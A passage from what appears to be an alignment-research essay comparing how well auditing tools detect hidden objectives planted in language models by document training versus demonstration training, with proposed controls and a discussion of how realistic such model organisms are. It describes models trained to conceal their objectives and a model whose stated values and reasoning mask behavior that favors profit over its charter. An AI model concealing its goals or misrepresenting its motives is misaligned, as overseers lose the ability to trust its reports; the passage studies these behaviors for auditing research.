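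$$G_{\text{text}} - G_{\text{default}} = \Delta R_{\text{text}} - \Delta R_{\text{default}} + (\beta_{\text{text}} - \beta_{\text{default}})\,\Delta b$$

A difference in strength between document-trained and demonstration-trained models cancels out if it affects both detectors equally. It probably affects the default investigator more, because that investigator has to see the behavior in conversation. If document-trained models were weaker, the default investigator's gap would understate their general advantage, and the 37-point difference would be too large. But only a very large shortfall in strength could account for a difference that big.

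The comparison also holds when measured in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. This is a useful check because percentages can mislead when one rate is close to 100. With text completion, the odds of success were about 12 times as high on document-trained models as on demonstration-trained ones. For the default investigator, they were at most about twice as high.

The last row of the table matters most to someone choosing a tool. Text completion adds at least 41 points to what conversation achieves on document-trained models, but at most about 4 on demonstration-trained models. A developer who tested it only on document-trained models would therefore overestimate how much it helps on demonstration-trained ones. An auditor whose target has never read a description of its objective should expect a gain closer to 4 points.

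The calculation shows that this tool's advantage depends on something specific to the document-trained models, most likely the text of the documents. Those models may still have the objective, since a model could both have it and be able to recite a report about it.

### When two detectors agree

Agreement between two detectors may add little evidence if the model learned its objective from documents. Suppose PRISM-4 generates a confession that it favors Russia, and an activation oracle's output also mentions Russian interests. Both answers may come from the same sentence in those documents about PRISM-4's advice on sanctions.

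Campbell and Fiske based their method on independence. They quoted the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who wrote that a historian can be reasonably confident in an account when the sources are numerous, independent and in agreement. If two chronicles were copied from the same lost original, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

The loss of evidence can be complete. Let $G$ mean that the model has the goal, $D$ that it has learned a description of the goal, $A$ that it admits to the goal and $W$ that the white-box tool reports it. For a document-trained model, the auditor should ask how much the two results favor having the goal over having only the description:

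$$\frac{P(A, W \mid G, D)}{P(A, W \mid \neg G, D)}$$

Suppose each of two detectors reports the goal in 60 percent of models that have learned the description, whether or not they pursue the goal, and in 5 percent of models that have not learned it. An auditor who overlooked the documents and treated the detectors as independent would calculate a likelihood ratio of $(0.60/0.05)^2 = 144$ in favor of the goal. But models that have only learned the description trigger both detectors as often as models that also pursue the goal, so the correct ratio is 1.

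AuditBench's detectors have even more in common, because Sheshadri and colleagues used the same probing questions to measure confessions and to collect activations for the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle. A question about hidden goals may prompt a document-trained model to recall the documents, which would affect both its answer and its activations.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a description and a model's conduct can diverge in a much larger model. The study used a fictional job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Before the model's chat training, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has roughly 110 billion parameters, on invented documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew is available. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of dispatch decisions.

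In one version of these examples, following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which one mattered. In another version, 164 of the examples (2 percent) showed the assistant putting profit ahead of the charter. The researchers tested a model trained on each version on decisions where the two motives conflict. The first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. In ordinary conversation, however, the two models scored about the same on knowledge and recitation of the charter, and their answers were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

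The second model's description of itself matched the documents but not its behavior. Reading its reasoning might not have revealed the mismatch. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma model that reasons before it answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the charter documents, then chose profit anyway. An auditor who read such a model's answers and reasoning could wrongly conclude that it acts on the charter.

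Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when they have less in common. With a document-trained model, it is better to pair a confession with a behavioral test in a situation the documents never describe.

### Four controls

Researchers can also change what the model reads and check whether the detector's score changes. The table gives the result each explanation predicts. These predictions assume that the compared models show the behavior equally strongly, except where the control is meant to remove it.

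| Control | If the detector responds to the objective | If it responds to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about a different model | It reports no objective in the model under audit | It still reports the described objective |
| Documents that show the conduct without naming the objective | Its score stays about the same | Its score falls |
| Demonstrations without any description | It still finds the objective | It mostly fails |
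| Tuning on one route and testing on the other | It keeps most of its advantage | It loses most of its advantage |

**Documents about a different model.** For this control, researchers would train a model on documents reporting that another AI, with a name such as ORION-2, favors Russia. They would check that the model gives balanced advice under the name PRISM-4, then audit it under that name. If a detector still attributed the loyalty to PRISM-4, it would be responding to the topic of the documents. The judge would have to distinguish that mistake from a correct report that the model was trained on documents about ORION-2.

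AuditBench has no models of this kind. Marks and colleagues ran a related check using news articles that attributed preferences to groups other than reward models, but it tested the model's behavior, not a detector. The charter experiment is closer in one respect, because its second model was trained on documents about one motive but acted on another. When asked about its motive, that model gave the one from the documents.

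Szablewski and colleagues used documents that more or less show the conduct without naming the objective, and found no consistent advantage for them over demonstrations. This suggests that explicit descriptions contribute to the large gap in AuditBench, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it, including a seventyfold difference in model size. Confirming it would require planting the same trait with both kinds of documents, in the same base model and at the same strength.

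Baines and colleagues made the opposite change, removing examples of conduct and leaving descriptions. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in the later examples of dispatch decisions, so the models could learn them only from the documents. After training on the original documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a control not trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37 and 26 percent. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed AIs following the two rules with an equal quantity of general description, the improvement shrank in both models.

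The original documents had therefore worked partly as demonstrations written as articles. This complicates the comparison between routes, because they differ both in whether the text is an article or a conversation and in whether it states the objective or shows it in action. A benchmark could vary these separately by planting each objective with articles that state it, articles that show it, conversations that state it and conversations that show it. If explicit statements raised a detector's score in both articles and conversations, the format would matter less than the contents.

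One control is a model trained on demonstrations that never describe the hidden behavior. AuditBench's demonstration-trained models come close to this before concealment training. KTO concealment training weakens the control because its negative examples are confessions that name the behavior. Training makes those confessions less likely, but it could also teach the model what the behavior is. If so, the detectors did not benefit, since demonstration-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. A clean test would use the models with SFT concealment, whose training replies had the admissions removed, or the versions before concealment training.

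Demonstrations can contain descriptions by accident, because an assistant that follows a rule may mention the rule while explaining its choice. Shenoy and colleagues guarded against this when they made the models for training their introspection adapter. For models that follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home, they rewrote replies that mentioned the rule openly. They also included examples in which the trigger was wrong and the habit should not appear.

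A detector may also fail on a model trained on description-free demonstrations because the model learned only a collection of habits, so there is no objective to detect. Researchers would need to show that the model pursues the objective in new situations before they blame the detector.

**Tuning on one route and testing on the other.** Shenoy and colleagues partly ran this test with the introspection adapter, which they trained mostly on models that had learned from example replies. They tested it on all 56 AuditBench models, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. Even if all six failures were among the 28 document-trained models, it succeeded at least once on the other 22. The adapter therefore did not need to encounter AuditBench-style documents during its own training to work on models trained with them.

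This is the easier direction, however, because a document-trained model has already learned a description of its behavior, and the adapter may only have to make the model state it. A detector tuned on document-trained models and tested on demonstration-trained ones wouldn't have this advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on six behaviors planted by both routes, so the AuditBench results don't test this harder direction. Someone could test it by repeating the tuning with only the six document-trained models, then auditing the demonstration-trained models with the other eight behaviors, so that neither the behaviors nor the route were part of the tuning.

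### Which route resembles an accidental objective

These controls can show that a score depends on the training route, but they can't settle researchers' disagreement about which route better predicts results for a commercial model.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that nobody knows which training configuration best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways. They also suspect that all their models may be too easy to audit, because training on one narrow behavior changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A concerning behavior that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

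This position is reasonable, but it doesn't address what an auditor should do when the two kinds of model give different results. Text completion has an average success rate of 58 percent across the four AuditBench groups, but that figure isn't accurate for either training route. The average also depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark contains. Reporting a separate rate for each route avoids both problems and lets an auditor decide which rate is more relevant.

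Szablewski and colleagues argue for integrated training, which resembles how an accidental goal would develop while a model was learning many other things. Their argument is strongest on the training procedure. The low readability of the integrated models doesn't make them realistic, because a model can be hard to read for reasons unrelated to accidental goals.

When models learned a trait through distillation, from the replies of another trained model, guesses based on activation oracles were correct 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled models as cheap and difficult test cases. That is a good reason to include them in a benchmark, but their difficulty doesn't establish that an accidental goal would look like a copied one.

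Wang and colleagues use a different standard, closeness to the base model. All eleven earlier studies they reviewed had measured the planted behavior, but none had fully measured the general quality of the model's conversation. Meeting their standard would remove many artifacts of clumsy training. But an accidental goal could arise during long reinforcement learning that changes a model a great deal, so a model that stays close to an earlier version is not necessarily more realistic. Their activation measure also treats a readable trace as a defect, so models that activation-based detectors cannot read score better.

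There is also a case for planting objectives with documents. Baines and colleagues describe training on documents about an AI's intended values as a prominent approach to alignment, though they caution that their methods may not match what frontier companies do. A commercial model trained this way would have been trained on descriptions of the goals its developers intended, while an accidental goal would more likely come from later examples and rewards. In the charter experiment, 2 percent of the examples were enough to reverse the model's behavior without changing its descriptions of itself. A detector that mainly recovers goals described in documents would therefore report the intended goal and falsely reassure the developers.

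Reinforcement learning may widen this separation. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the charter documents and then trained it on decisions that fit both motives. With supervised training, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a control that had not been given the documents. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. If accidental goals mostly arise through rewards, demonstrations are probably the better way to imitate them, at least for testing self-report, because neither rewards nor demonstrations include a description of the goal.

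Any planted objective may produce the same behavior as one that arises by accident, but for different reasons. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use mouse strains that reliably develop tumors, because a young mouse with one altered gene may develop them for different reasons than an elderly patient does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) uses the term "surrogate" for an animal that substitutes for a particular target, and notes that medical researchers often choose surrogates that share a disease's symptoms rather than its causes. Most language models with planted objectives are surrogates of this kind, because researchers reproduce the symptom, such as advice slanted toward Russia, by a process that no company would use by accident.

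The encyclopedia also discusses what might justify drawing conclusions from such a substitute. The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie emphasize background knowledge, such as common ancestry and shared mechanisms. A planted Llama model shares most of its history with an ordinary Llama model, so a finding about how activations represent a topic could well apply to both. But they don't share the origin of the objective, which is what matters for the route effect. Common ancestry therefore gives little support to a detector's score if that score depends on how the model acquired the objective.

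Shenoy and colleagues provide some evidence on how well an adapter can reveal an objective that was in the model before the adapter was trained. They trained a new adapter on each of two AuditBench models with planted behaviors, without teaching it to report the existing behavior. With these adapters, only 8 and 10 percent of answers described the behavior correctly, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behaviors were added after the adapter's training. The behaviors were planted, but they were already in the starting model, much as an accidental goal would be if it had developed before anyone began looking for recent changes.

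A model with a planted objective can be useful without resembling one that acquired its objective by accident. The encyclopedia gives the example of rabbits, which doctors once used in pregnancy tests because the animals reacted to human hormones. The rabbits were instruments and didn't need to be good models of human pregnancy. A document-trained model could similarly test whether a detector works at all. If a detector can't find an objective that 40,000 documents describe, its failure to find one in a commercial model is very weak evidence that the model has none.
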